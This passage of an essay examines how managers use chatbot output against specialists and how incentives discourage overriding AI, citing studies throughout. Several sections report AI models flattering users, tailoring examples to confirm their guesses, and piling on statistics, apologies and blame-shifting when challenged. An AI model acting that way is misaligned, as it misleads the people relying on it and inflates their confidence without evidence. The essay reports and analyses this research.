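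Participants rated the chatbot much higher than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations for trustworthiness and for how convincing its advice was, and by slightly more for rationality. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. It also endorsed participants' own plans more often, a form of sycophancy.

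Yet people donated similar amounts whoever had advised them. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One reason may be that when the chatbot and the human advisers suggested an amount, it was almost the same, about £36. If the chatbot had recommended a very different amount, its better reputation might have mattered.

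The human advisers in this experiment were other participants with no special knowledge of charity or money, so it did not test AI against specialists. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human. Donation decisions also have no correct answer, so people can reasonably follow their own values. The engineer has more reason than these advisers to expect people to listen. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a manager who praises a chatbot will do what it recommends.

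Together, the bank and chatbot studies also suggest that people can trust humans and AI for different reasons. The bank's customers seem to have wanted someone to share an uncomfortable decision with, while the chatbot's users valued its facts and reasons. A manager who wanted both might go to the engineer for reassurance and to the chatbot for arguments, so each would influence her at a different point in the decision.

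### What executives report about themselves

None of these experiments measured how often executives prefer an AI's answer to a colleague's at work. Pollsters have asked them directly, and the most quoted result comes from a British poll of business leaders, which the market research agency 3Gem conducted, according to Futurism. ITPro reports that 46 per cent of the leaders now rely more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 70 per cent second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI's recommendation. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) adds that 65 per cent feel decision-making has become less collaborative as a result.

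Confluent published the survey, and its report, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, describes the respondents as 200 British chief executives, founders and other top executives. If the sample were random, the 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Confluent sells software for moving data quickly, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It reports that 85 per cent of the same leaders want to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer, a job so specialised that these leaders may not be typical. And 59 per cent said they still frequently rely on gut instinct.

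According to ITPro's summary, 62 per cent of the leaders use AI to make most of their decisions, but executives seem to spend little time using it. Futurism's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About two thirds used AI themselves, and average use was 1.5 hours a week. The two findings can both be true, because an executive can ask a chatbot about an important decision in five minutes, but 1.5 hours leaves little time for most of a week's decisions.

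Another survey, from August 2026, compares people at different levels. Charter, a research and media company that covers work, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs at firms with at least 100 employees. ПРАЙМ's *Axios* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the American site Axios's report, gives these figures:

| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
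|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Middle managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Employees who don't manage others | 2,952 | 16.3% |

The gap between managers and other employees is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the gap between executives and middle managers could easily be. Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, thinks executives rely on AI because they are under pressure to answer many questions at once. Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026) reports his view that AI lets them appear fast and confident even when they don't know all the details. The survey didn't test this explanation, and it left out people who don't use AI at work, who presumably trust it less. It also measured only self-reported trust, not whether people acted on AI recommendations.

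Small changes in who is asked and how can produce very different figures. In a survey that Fair Play Talks describes, 28 per cent of employees said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, well above Charter's figure for employees without management duties. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of more than 1,000 American workers turn first to their own judgement or that of coworkers or managers. That survey came from a company that sells an AI tool for writing CVs. Someone can also ask a colleague first and then believe the chatbot, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't rule out many workers trusting AI more than people.

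Differences in what people know could also explain Charter's comparison. An employee who tests control systems all day is often a specialist in the matters she decides. An executive has to decide about control systems, leases and pensions in the same afternoon, and may be right to think that an AI knows more than she does about all three. Charter asked people to compare AI with their own judgement, not with a specialist's, so it would count an executive among the 32.8 per cent even if she trusted her engineer most, the chatbot second and herself least.

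## How AI output is used to argue against specialists

Instead of averaging her engineer's estimate with a chatbot's plan, a manager can use the chatbot to argue against the estimate. In the delivery-date example, the engineer has explained that most of his extra seven months are for safety certification. The manager pastes his explanation into the chatbot and asks whether he is being too cautious. Within seconds she has a page of eight objections, including that the team could start certification while it is still programming or pay a consultant to prepare the documents. She forwards the page to the engineer as a second opinion and asks him to respond to each point.

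The specialist now has to check whether each of the chatbot's suggestions would work for this product and laboratory, which takes most of a day. If the manager can't follow his answers, she can paste them into the chatbot and send him another page of suggestions. She may be acting in good faith, because she has a customer waiting and few other ways to test what he says.

### What the chatbot doesn't know

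The manager left out of her question which safety standard applies and why the laboratory rejected the earlier prototypes, so the eight objections are about certification in general. She left these facts out because she doesn't know that they matter, which is one reason the firm employs an engineer.

In *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, Yahnite (2026) describes a similar disagreement. She advises small firms on sales, and one client's chief executive came to a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation to buy ZoomInfo, a tool for finding potential customers. She had recommended a rival, Apollo, which she thought suited the company's budget and needs better. In her view, the chatbot had not accounted for the circumstances the company had hired her to understand. But Yahnite sells this kind of advice, and her article gives no results for either product, so readers can't tell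 whose recommendation was better.

Lawyers make the same complaint in Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas*. They say chatbots lack the full context of a client's case and the history of similar ones, and often give clients a false idea of what is possible. One lawyer said ChatGPT was telling people they had a "killer case", and another said clients then stop believing their lawyer. A client who gave the chatbot the contract, the correspondence and the relevant statute might get a much better answer, but she would have to know which documents to include.

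### Why the answer tends to favour the person asking

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the views its user has expressed. Training probably contributes to it, because developers adjust models to give answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. In one set of tests, the user stated a view and the model then chose between two answers, so a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed in 72 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. The researchers also asked it for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said they really liked a piece, the feedback was more positive than without the remark in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that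 showed a difference. When the user said they really disliked it, the figure was 2.2 per cent. A manager who asks a model whether her engineer is being too cautious is therefore probably influencing its answer.

In another test, the model read about personal conflicts from each party's side, and in about a quarter of them it cleared both parties of blame. If the manager and the engineer each described their disagreement to the same chatbot, it might support both of them.

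The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues shows how far a model's advice can shift towards what its user already wants. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-5.5 to divide the £97 prize, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with people who had already stated a preference, it suggested giving about £37 on average. It affirmed the user's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Both very rarely challenged users openly, so a manager who consulted a friend instead might not have heard much disagreement.

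Models may also favour a plausible claim when the user has expressed no opinion. *Unstable Intelligence*, an article in *Rutgers Business Review*, tested whether ChatGPT could tell which research hypotheses had turned out to be true. In 2024, ChatGPT correctly identified only 13.6 per cent of the hypotheses that the results had not supported. The suggestion that certification could overlap with programming also sounds plausible, so a model may favour it even if it is wrong.

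### How agreement can raise confidence without evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

belief after an example ∝ belief before it × chance of seeing that example if the belief is true

Suppose the manager is initially 50 per cent confident that systems like this one usually take less than six months. If they do, she expects 80 per cent of comparable projects to have finished within six months. If they usually take longer, she expects 40 per cent. Each project she hears about that finished within six months should then double her odds that such systems are usually quick. After three, the odds are 8 to 1, and her confidence is 89 per cent.

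This calculation is correct only if the choice of the three projects did not depend on her opinion. If she told the chatbot that six months sounded right and it picked projects to match, she would have heard about quick projects even if most were slow. Batista and Griffiths show that when a chatbot generates examples from each user's guess, each user becomes more confident in that guess, while the average belief across many users does not change.

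In an experiment testing this, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with the help of GPT-5.1. They saw 2-4-6 and then two more sets, and after each set they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two can't discover the mistake from 8-10-12, which fits both rules, but can from 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

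| How the chatbot chose the new sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule least often but still became more confident. People who saw random sets found it five times as often, and their confidence fell steeply, which was appropriate because most of their guesses were wrong. More people in this group left before giving a final rating, so the table's comparison of confidence is less exact than it appears.

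Evidence from ordinary discussions is mixed. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with more or less agreeable versions of the model. Participants' confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions. When the researchers instructed the model to judge claims on their merits, confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary version. That difference is less certain because the comparison across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

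People also trusted the stricter version less, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, although it was far better at keeping to correct answers under pressure. They may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. When an engineer tells his manager something unwelcome, she can turn to an AI model that she probably finds more agreeable.

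### Whether a chatbot can serve as a second opinion

A manager who asks a chatbot to criticise an engineer's explanation may call the result a second opinion. In medicine, a second opinion usually means that another doctor examines the same patient, but the chatbot has only the manager's summary and the engineer's explanation. The label still puts pressure on the engineer, because he looks defensive if he refuses to discuss the criticism.

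*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published by *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment comparing forecasts made after consulting ChatGPT with forecasts made after talking to peers. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of the chip maker Nvidia's recent share prices and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed the share in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then made a revised forecast.

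In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their first ones, and the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give a figure with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, but the executives may have just copied the precision of the chatbot's figures.

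Every forecast was for the same share on the same date, so the accuracy result depends on a single outcome. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the optimistic group might have done better. But other research suggests that their optimism wasn't a coincidence. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts assume recent trends in share prices will continue more than they do. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. An executive who showed ChatGPT a rising chart would probably have received an optimistic forecast.

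The experiment used a version of ChatGPT without current market data, which many chatbots can now search for. The peers were fellow managers and executives, so the experiment supports talking to colleagues but doesn't show what happens when a chatbot contradicts a specialist. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the detail in ChatGPT's answers impressed the executives, and that people in a group moderated their views to avoid looking naive, but the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

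### What happens when someone challenges the chatbot

The engineer might try to settle the matter by questioning the chatbot himself, but a study of management consultants suggests that this can produce more argument instead of a correction. Randazzo and colleagues analysed the conversations of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work, as Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants were choosing which of an invented company's clothing brands to recommend for investment, and they wrote 4,339 prompts in all.

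When consultants questioned the model's recommendation, its replies first added supporting statistics and other information. If they persisted, the replies offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. With further questioning, the replies combined more kinds of appeal. Some presented errors as minor or attributed them to the consultant's failure to supply data. Others set out precise-looking comparisons or used "we" to make the exchange feel like a partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

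*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If only the 72 tried to check the model, most of the consultants never argued with it, and their failure to check may matter more than the model's persuasiveness.

The critic Stephen Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that sticks to its recommendation and gives more reasons may be doing what a good analyst would do. Counting rhetorical tactics also doesn't show how often they changed a consultant's mind.

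The newer model that Naveed and Fain tested had the opposite weakness of giving way under pressure. When a user kept pressing for a different answer, it ended with the correct one in only 59.6 per cent of cases. This rose to 81.9 per cent when the model was instructed to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The difference from the consulting study may come from the model or from the kind of challenge. The consultants often asked for clarification or justification, whereas the user in this test kept supporting a rival answer.

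The engineer can't count on the chatbot to help his case, whichever answer it gives. If its answer stays at five months, the manager may take this as confirmation. If it changes to twelve, she may think he pushed until he got the answer he wanted. She can't learn the length of the laboratory's queue from either answer.

### What it costs to answer

The manager spent perhaps a minute on her question. If each of the eight objections takes the engineer 40 minutes to check, his reply takes more than five hours. He might need to read the standard, search old emails and ask the laboratory whether it accepts partial submissions. He can't safely skip the weak objections, because the manager can't tell which ones are weak and may think he has no answer to those he skips.

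No experiment seems to have measured this difference, but in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot wrote roughly ten times as much text per minute of conversation as the human advisers.

Much of the AI output used to argue against specialists consists of factual claims, each of which takes time to check. AIhub, a site that reports on AI research, describes experiments in which chatbots argued for political candidates. A model became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate on average, but a reader would still have to check them to find the inaccurate ones.

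In *When Clients Bring Their Own AI* (Ontario Bar Association, 2026), the lawyer Allan Ritchie writes that clients used AI output to challenge his advice twice in one week. A client had pasted Ritchie's confidential legal advice into the free version of ChatGPT, which is not confidential, and asked him about all the issues it raised. Ritchie thought it was probably a waste of time to explain every way the long reply did not fit the client's situation. If he had billed for the explanation, the client would have paid for the time spent answering the chatbot's objections. When a salaried engineer has to explain why certification takes so long, the time comes out of the project, which can delay certification.

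The eight suggestions may still be worth the engineer's five hours if one of them saves a month. A second page will probably take as long to answer and contain fewer good ideas, because the obvious ones were on the first. The engineer could also ask a chatbot to write his reply, but then the manager would have two fluent texts that she can't check.

### What employees report

Several employees told the technology site Futurism about workplaces where the chatbot's view usually prevails, and IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* repeats some of their accounts. A lawyer at a legal technology start-up said that her manager required staff to discuss their ideas with the AI before every meeting and before communicating with him. According to her, he announced that the company would offer help with medical malpractice because ChatGPT had called it the world's leading cause of death.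 After further conversations with the chatbot, he decided that bankruptcy was a better business. She had three roles and titles there before she left.

An employee of a non-profit that provides food and nutrition advice said that her boss insisted on AI suggestions without asking whether they were feasible, and that decisions stalled because other people's ideas had not come from the AI. *"AI-galna" chefer får anställda att säga upp sig* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish business article, also reports that AI was steering hiring, dismissals and strategy at some companies. It draws on the same Futurism interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

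In *Does your boss have AI brain?*, an employee says that their boss ignored the team's experience and wanted summaries from Microsoft's Copilot instead. The team started writing its own summaries and presenting them as Copilot chats so that he would listen. If this account is accurate, the boss objected to the source of the advice more than to its content.

These accounts show that such disputes happen and how they can unfold, but not how common they are. Nearly all come from the person who lost the argument or resented having it. The managers might say that staff had blocked every new idea for years, or that ChatGPT was one of several reasons for a decision. Futurism's interviewees had a story to tell about an AI-obsessed boss, while employees whose managers use chatbots sensibly have little reason to contact a reporter.

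Experiments by Meyers and colleagues, described in Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026), suggest that managers tend to distrust work done with AI. Supervisors trusted an employee's report 68 per cent of the time when the employee had not used AI, and 24 per cent when the employee had. A manager can trust the answers she gets from a chatbot and still suspect that an employee who uses one has avoided the work. However, presenting a summary as a Copilot chat would probably make it less convincing to most supervisors like those in the study.

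### When the specialist is wrong

The engineer may deserve the challenge. He may be going by one unusually bad experience with the laboratory, or he may want a deadline he is sure to meet. People who depend on a specialist and can't check the work have to accept the specialist's mistakes along with the good advice, and a chatbot at least gives them questions to ask.

Specialists also have interests. Axios reports that lawyers worry about bad advice from chatbots, but also that AI could reduce the hours they can bill. A lawyer who dismisses a client's list of questions as useless may be right, but he would have the same incentive to dismiss a list that exposed unnecessary work. Specialists also disagree with each other. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, fewer than half of unaided physicians' decisions matched a treatment that the expert panel had rated among the best.

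AI advice does sometimes correct specialists. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, it led pathology experts to correct some of their wrong answers, and in the Swedish screening trial it helped find more breast cancers. In both cases, however, the specialists used the AI themselves, it was built for their task, and they could look at the image again.

The randomised trial of diagnosis that Sánchez reviews is stronger evidence for chatbots. In it, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors without it, so a patient who had shown such a model the same information could often have raised a sound objection to her doctor's diagnosis. But the model received written cases in which someone had already gathered and selected the relevant facts, whereas the manager's summary of the control system did not mention certification.

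There is little good evidence on how often chatbots catch specialists' mistakes in companies. Successful corrections may also be less likely to become public than mistaken ones. A lawyer whose client's chatbot finds a missed deadline, for example, will probably fix the problem without publicising it.

### What makes a challenge informative

A challenge is informative if it is more likely to arise when the specialist is wrong than when he is right. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the engineer's estimate is far too long. If she asks a chatbot for objections, it might produce a convincing page for 95 of every 100 estimates that are far too long, but also for 90 of every 100 that are sound. Such a page should raise the chance she assigns from 30 per cent to only about 31 per cent.

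One of the chatbot's objections may be that laboratory queues change, so the engineer's experience could be out of date. This gives the manager a useful question, so she phones the laboratory and learns that its queue is now three weeks. Suppose she would expect an answer like that for 60 of every 100 estimates that are too long and 10 of every 100 that are sound. The laboratory's answer, rather than the chatbot's objection, is then evidence that should raise her probability that the engineer's estimate is too long from 30 to 72 per cent.

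An objection can be easier to check if it comes with a source. If the chatbot cites a clause of the safety standard that allows partial submissions, the engineer can look it up in a few minutes and dismiss the objection if the clause doesn't exist. He can't look up a general claim such as "Certification often takes less time than teams expect". A challenge can also identify a missing fact, such as whether the new system reuses parts that the laboratory has already approved. The engineer can answer that in one sentence, and the answer could shorten his estimate.

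Asking for criticism is not enough to get good evidence. In the number experiment by Batista and Griffiths, fewer people found the rule when they saw sets that contradicted their guesses than when they saw random sets. Similarly, the manager would learn more from how long the firm's last ten certified products took than from a list of only early or only late projects.

Instructions can make a model less likely to give way to its user, but they can't supply facts it doesn't have. Naveed and Fain instructed one version of a model to judge claims on their merits. It was much better than the ordinary version at keeping to correct answers, but it scored 53 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with the ordinary version's 54 per cent. Even if the manager words her question neutrally, the chatbot can't explain why the laboratory rejected the first two prototypes unless someone gives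 it the rejection letters.

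## How rewards and blame discourage people from overriding AI

A specialist can be fairly sure that an AI recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway, because wrongly following it and wrongly overriding it would have different consequences for him. In an invented example, Farid looks after the motors at a bottling plant. Software recommends which ones to replace at the next shutdown, and Farid can follow or override each recommendation. The plant later finds out whether each decision was right, because a motor he leaves in place either fails or doesn't, and the workshop tests the ones he removes. His supervisor then awards him bonus points.

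| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Farid follows it | 100 | 60 |
| Farid overrides it | 0 | 90 |

An employee gets 60 points for following a wrong recommendation because his supervisor thinks anyone would have trusted the software. He gets nothing for overriding a correct one, because he ignored a warning on the screen. A correct override earns him 90 points instead of 100, perhaps because it caused extra paperwork.

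Suppose Farid examines a motor and is 70 per cent confident that the software is wrong about it. If he follows the software, he can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 points. If he overrides it, he can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63 points. His expected score is therefore higher if he follows advice he thinks is probably wrong.

If he overrides the software, he loses 100 points if it is right and gains only 30 if it is wrong. Overriding therefore raises his expected score only when he is more than about 77 per cent confident that the software is wrong (100 / (100 + 30)). If a failed motor costs the plant as much as a needless replacement, overriding is better for the plant whenever his confidence exceeds 50 per cent. Over 100 motors about which he is rightly 70 per cent confident, he would make 70 correct decisions by overriding instead of 30, but would earn 900 fewer points than by following the software.

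Changing one payment at a time shows which has the most influence:

| Bonus scheme | Confidence above which overriding pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 77% |
| A correct override earns 100 instead of 90 | 71% |
| A wrong override earns 60 instead of 0 | 57% |
| Following wrong advice earns 0 instead of 60 | 53% |
| Correct decisions earn 100 and wrong ones 0, whoever was right | 50% |

Praising correct overrides makes little difference here. Most of the problem is that Farid's supervisor forgives a mistake he shares with the software (60 points) but not one he makes alone (0 points). Removing the 60 points would be the most effective single change, but it might also be the least fair, because Farid would have to answer for software errors he may have had no way to detect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports experiments in which some incentive schemes reduced overreliance.

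The points could stand for money, a promotion, an awkward meeting or the hour it takes to justify an override. Some insurers have reportedly set staff targets for keeping close to a prediction.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse this kind of situation mathematically. In most models of advice, a recommendation matters only because it gives people information. In theirs, it also becomes a default, and people face a penalty for departing from it, such as a possible audit. Decision makers then respond to the recommendation more than its information justifies. Farid may judge the software perfectly and still follow it too often, so this is not automation bias in the sense of misjudging evidence.

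The example assumes that Farid's confidence is justified. If he is right only half the time when he feels 77 per cent sure, the bonus scheme happens to correct his overconfidence, and the plant gets the overrides it wants. An employer who believes that specialists overrate their judgement may therefore have a reason to make overrides costly.

### An experiment on bonuses

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested in a laboratory whether managers reward people in this way. According to the press release on ResponseSource, a model produced a recommendation, and a decision maker chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. A manager then set the decision maker's bonus. In some versions the manager could see all the recommendations, and in others only one or none.

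Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision makers who overrode the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better result. Decision makers responded by following the AI even when their own judgement was better, and decision quality fell. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly.

The press release and Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) give neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty. The experiment is evidence that such a penalty can arise, but these accounts don't show whether it was closer to Farid's loss of 10 points for a correct override or his loss of 100 for a wrong one. The press release also concludes that many organisations over-rely on AI, which a laboratory experiment can't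 establish. The other headline mentions generative AI, but the press release describes only a model that makes recommendations, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that a manager consults informally.

The researchers had good reason to vary whether managers could see the AI's recommendation. A manager who sees it can easily compare the specialist's decision with it, while one who doesn't can't tell that anyone departed from it and has to judge the decision in some other way. The specialist's reasons are harder to see, particularly if they come from practical experience. Farid may have replaced a motor because it sounded wrong, but his supervisor sees only that he spent £4,000 on a new one when the software had recommended leaving the old one alone.

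### Why a manager may distrust overrides

Managers can also have sound reasons to be suspicious of overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined how accurately judges decided on bail when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study found suggestive evidence that these judges more often used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

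Suppose that ten engineers each override their plant's software ten times. Nine of them are right four times each, and the tenth is right eight times. In total, 44 of the 100 overrides are right. A supervisor who knows only this average concludes that an override is usually a mistake and starts to penalise overrides. If everyone then follows the software, the plant avoids 54 mistakes by the first nine engineers and loses 36 of their correct decisions. But it also loses eight of the tenth engineer's correct decisions and avoids only two mistakes.

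If the supervisor recorded the overrides by person, she could leave the tenth engineer alone. But this would be difficult with only ten cases each, because an engineer who was no better than a coin toss would get at least eight right about 5 per cent of the time. With ten such engineers, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Courts face a further difficulty, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Comparing the bail judges with the algorithm required new statistical methods, which few employers could develop.

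### The recommendation as cover

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) suggests that an algorithm's recommendation can change bail decisions by making mistakes easier to defend. It compares cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 56.

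If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that judges fear this mistake less when an algorithm has recommended leniency, because the recommendation protects their reputation. In Farid's table, this corresponds to the difference between 60 points and 0. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can tell from the decisions alone what a judge was worried about.

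This protection can also improve decisions. A judge who believes that a defendant is safe to release might keep him in jail for fear of a newspaper headline, and the algorithm's recommendation may give her the confidence to release him. Similarly, a safety engineer could use a cautious recommendation to resist a manager who wants to save money. Whether the protection helps or harms depends on what people would have done without it. It does harm if it lets the delivery-date manager promise delivery in five months when she knows that is unrealistic.

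How an organisation presents its AI may affect how closely managers check its work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group surveyed managers in human resources and finance and ran a randomised experiment on AI agents that companies present as employees, with names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that, in their July 2026 paper, managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully once they thought of it as a coworker instead of software.

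One possible reason managers check an AI agent's work less when it has a job title is that a coworker seems able to share the blame. When a human analyst makes an error, her manager can say that the analyst should have caught it. Nobody can discipline an AI agent, so if the manager reviews its work as lightly as a trusted colleague's, nobody both feels responsible for errors and can be held responsible for them. But managers may also check less because a job title suggests competence. In that case, holding them accountable for the agent's errors would help only if they also learned how often it makes errors.

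### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 economic theory of how people lose influence over decisions, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A director may have to approve every purchase, but if she knows nothing about pumps and always signs what the pump engineer proposes, the engineer has real authority over pump purchases.

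In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. When the boss has the right to decide, she chooses the project she prefers if she has learned enough, and otherwise accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, so his work is worth less to him the more often the boss forms her own view.

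Suppose the delivery-date manager used to form her own view of an estimate 20 per cent of the time and relied on the engineer's careful estimate the other 80 per cent. Having his estimate used is worth 100 points to him, and he will do a day of careful work only if he expects more than 50 points from it. He expected 80, so he did the work. Now the manager has a chatbot and forms her own view 60 per cent of the time. He expects only 40 points from a careful estimate, so he gives her a rough figure instead.

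In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who forms a view has learned something, so the organisation gets some benefit in return for the subordinate's lost effort. A manager who uses a chatbot may believe she has learned something when she hasn't. The firm then loses the engineer's careful work and ends up with a plan that leaves out safety certification. The manager may also notice that the engineer's estimates have become sloppy and conclude that she was right to rely on the chatbot.

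Aghion and Tirole also pointed out that a boss with too much to supervise in effect leaves her subordinates with real authority, because she has no time to form her own view. Chatbots weaken the protection this gives specialists. A manager with twelve engineers could never study all their estimates herself, but she can paste each one into a chatbot in a morning.

One remedy in the model is to give the subordinate the right to decide, which makes him work harder because nobody can overrule what he finds. But he may then choose a project that suits him better than it suits the firm, such as one with a comfortable deadline.

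In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans apply a similar trade-off to a firm that can let either a person or an AI make a decision. The AI's choice is closer to what the firm wants, but the firm may need the person to put effort into finding the best option. Suppose an AI chooses correctly in 80 per cent of cases. A buyer chooses correctly in 90 per cent if she visits suppliers first and in 60 per cent if she doesn't, and she makes the visits only if the choice will be hers. The firm should let her decide, unless it expects her to skip the visits anyway, in which case it should let the AI decide.

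In the model, a firm that wants the person's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased one. A very reliable AI leaves the buyer little reason to visit suppliers, but she has more reason to go if the AI might choose badly without her effort. Real firms seldom buy bad software on purpose to keep their staff alert. The result also depends on how much the effort adds. If a better AI were right in 97 per cent of cases, the firm would do better to use it and save the buyer's travel costs.

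Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* combines a model of this tension with an experiment on recruiters, which the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes in a passage quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by mathematical ability, which was not obvious from the applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This fits the idea that people make less effort when good advice is available, but a firm that gets this result should also ask how the AI would have done by itself.

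Together, these models show why a written right to override may have little effect. The plant's rules may give Farid formal authority, meaning the final decision on every motor. But if he loses money whenever he overrides the software at 70 per cent confidence, the software has the real authority in those cases, and he has less reason to examine the motors at all.

### Why overriding may not settle who is better

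*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) explains why a specialist who keeps overriding a good system may not notice her mistakes, even with experience. It models a person who supervises a machine over many similar decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who doesn't know at first which of them is the better judge. She learns whether the machine was right only if she acts. If the machine recommends a biopsy and she decides against it, there is no tissue to examine.

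Suppose that a doctor and an AI disagree about 70 patients. For 50 of them, the AI recommends a biopsy and she thinks it unnecessary. She doesn't perform these biopsies, so she doesn't find out that the AI is right about 30 of the patients. For the other 20, she performs a biopsy against the AI's advice and finds cancer in 12. She was right in 12 of the 20 disagreements whose outcome she saw, so she honestly believes that she is the better judge. Over all 70, however, she was right 32 times and the AI 38 times.

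She could test the AI by performing biopsies she thinks are unnecessary, but De Véricourt and Gurkan assume in their model that she won't, because the stakes are high and she wants the best decision for her current patient. They show that she may remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever dismissing it. In other circumstances, she may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. Frequent overrides are therefore not always a sign of inherent mistrust, as Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* points out. In a press release from ESMT Berlin, Gurkan says people should take account of the machine's advice continually, not selectively.

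In practice, an untreated cancer is often discovered later, when it causes symptoms. But the doctor may learn of it only if the patient returns to the same hospital, which may have replaced the software by then.

Penalties for overriding can also prevent an organisation from learning when its specialists are right. When Farid follows a recommendation that he thinks is wrong and the motor fails, the plant learns that the software made a mistake, but not that Farid had expected the failure, unless somebody wrote down his opinion first. If he almost never overrides the software for a year, the plant may conclude from the log that he has nothing to add and decide to do without him.

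### The pressure to look independent

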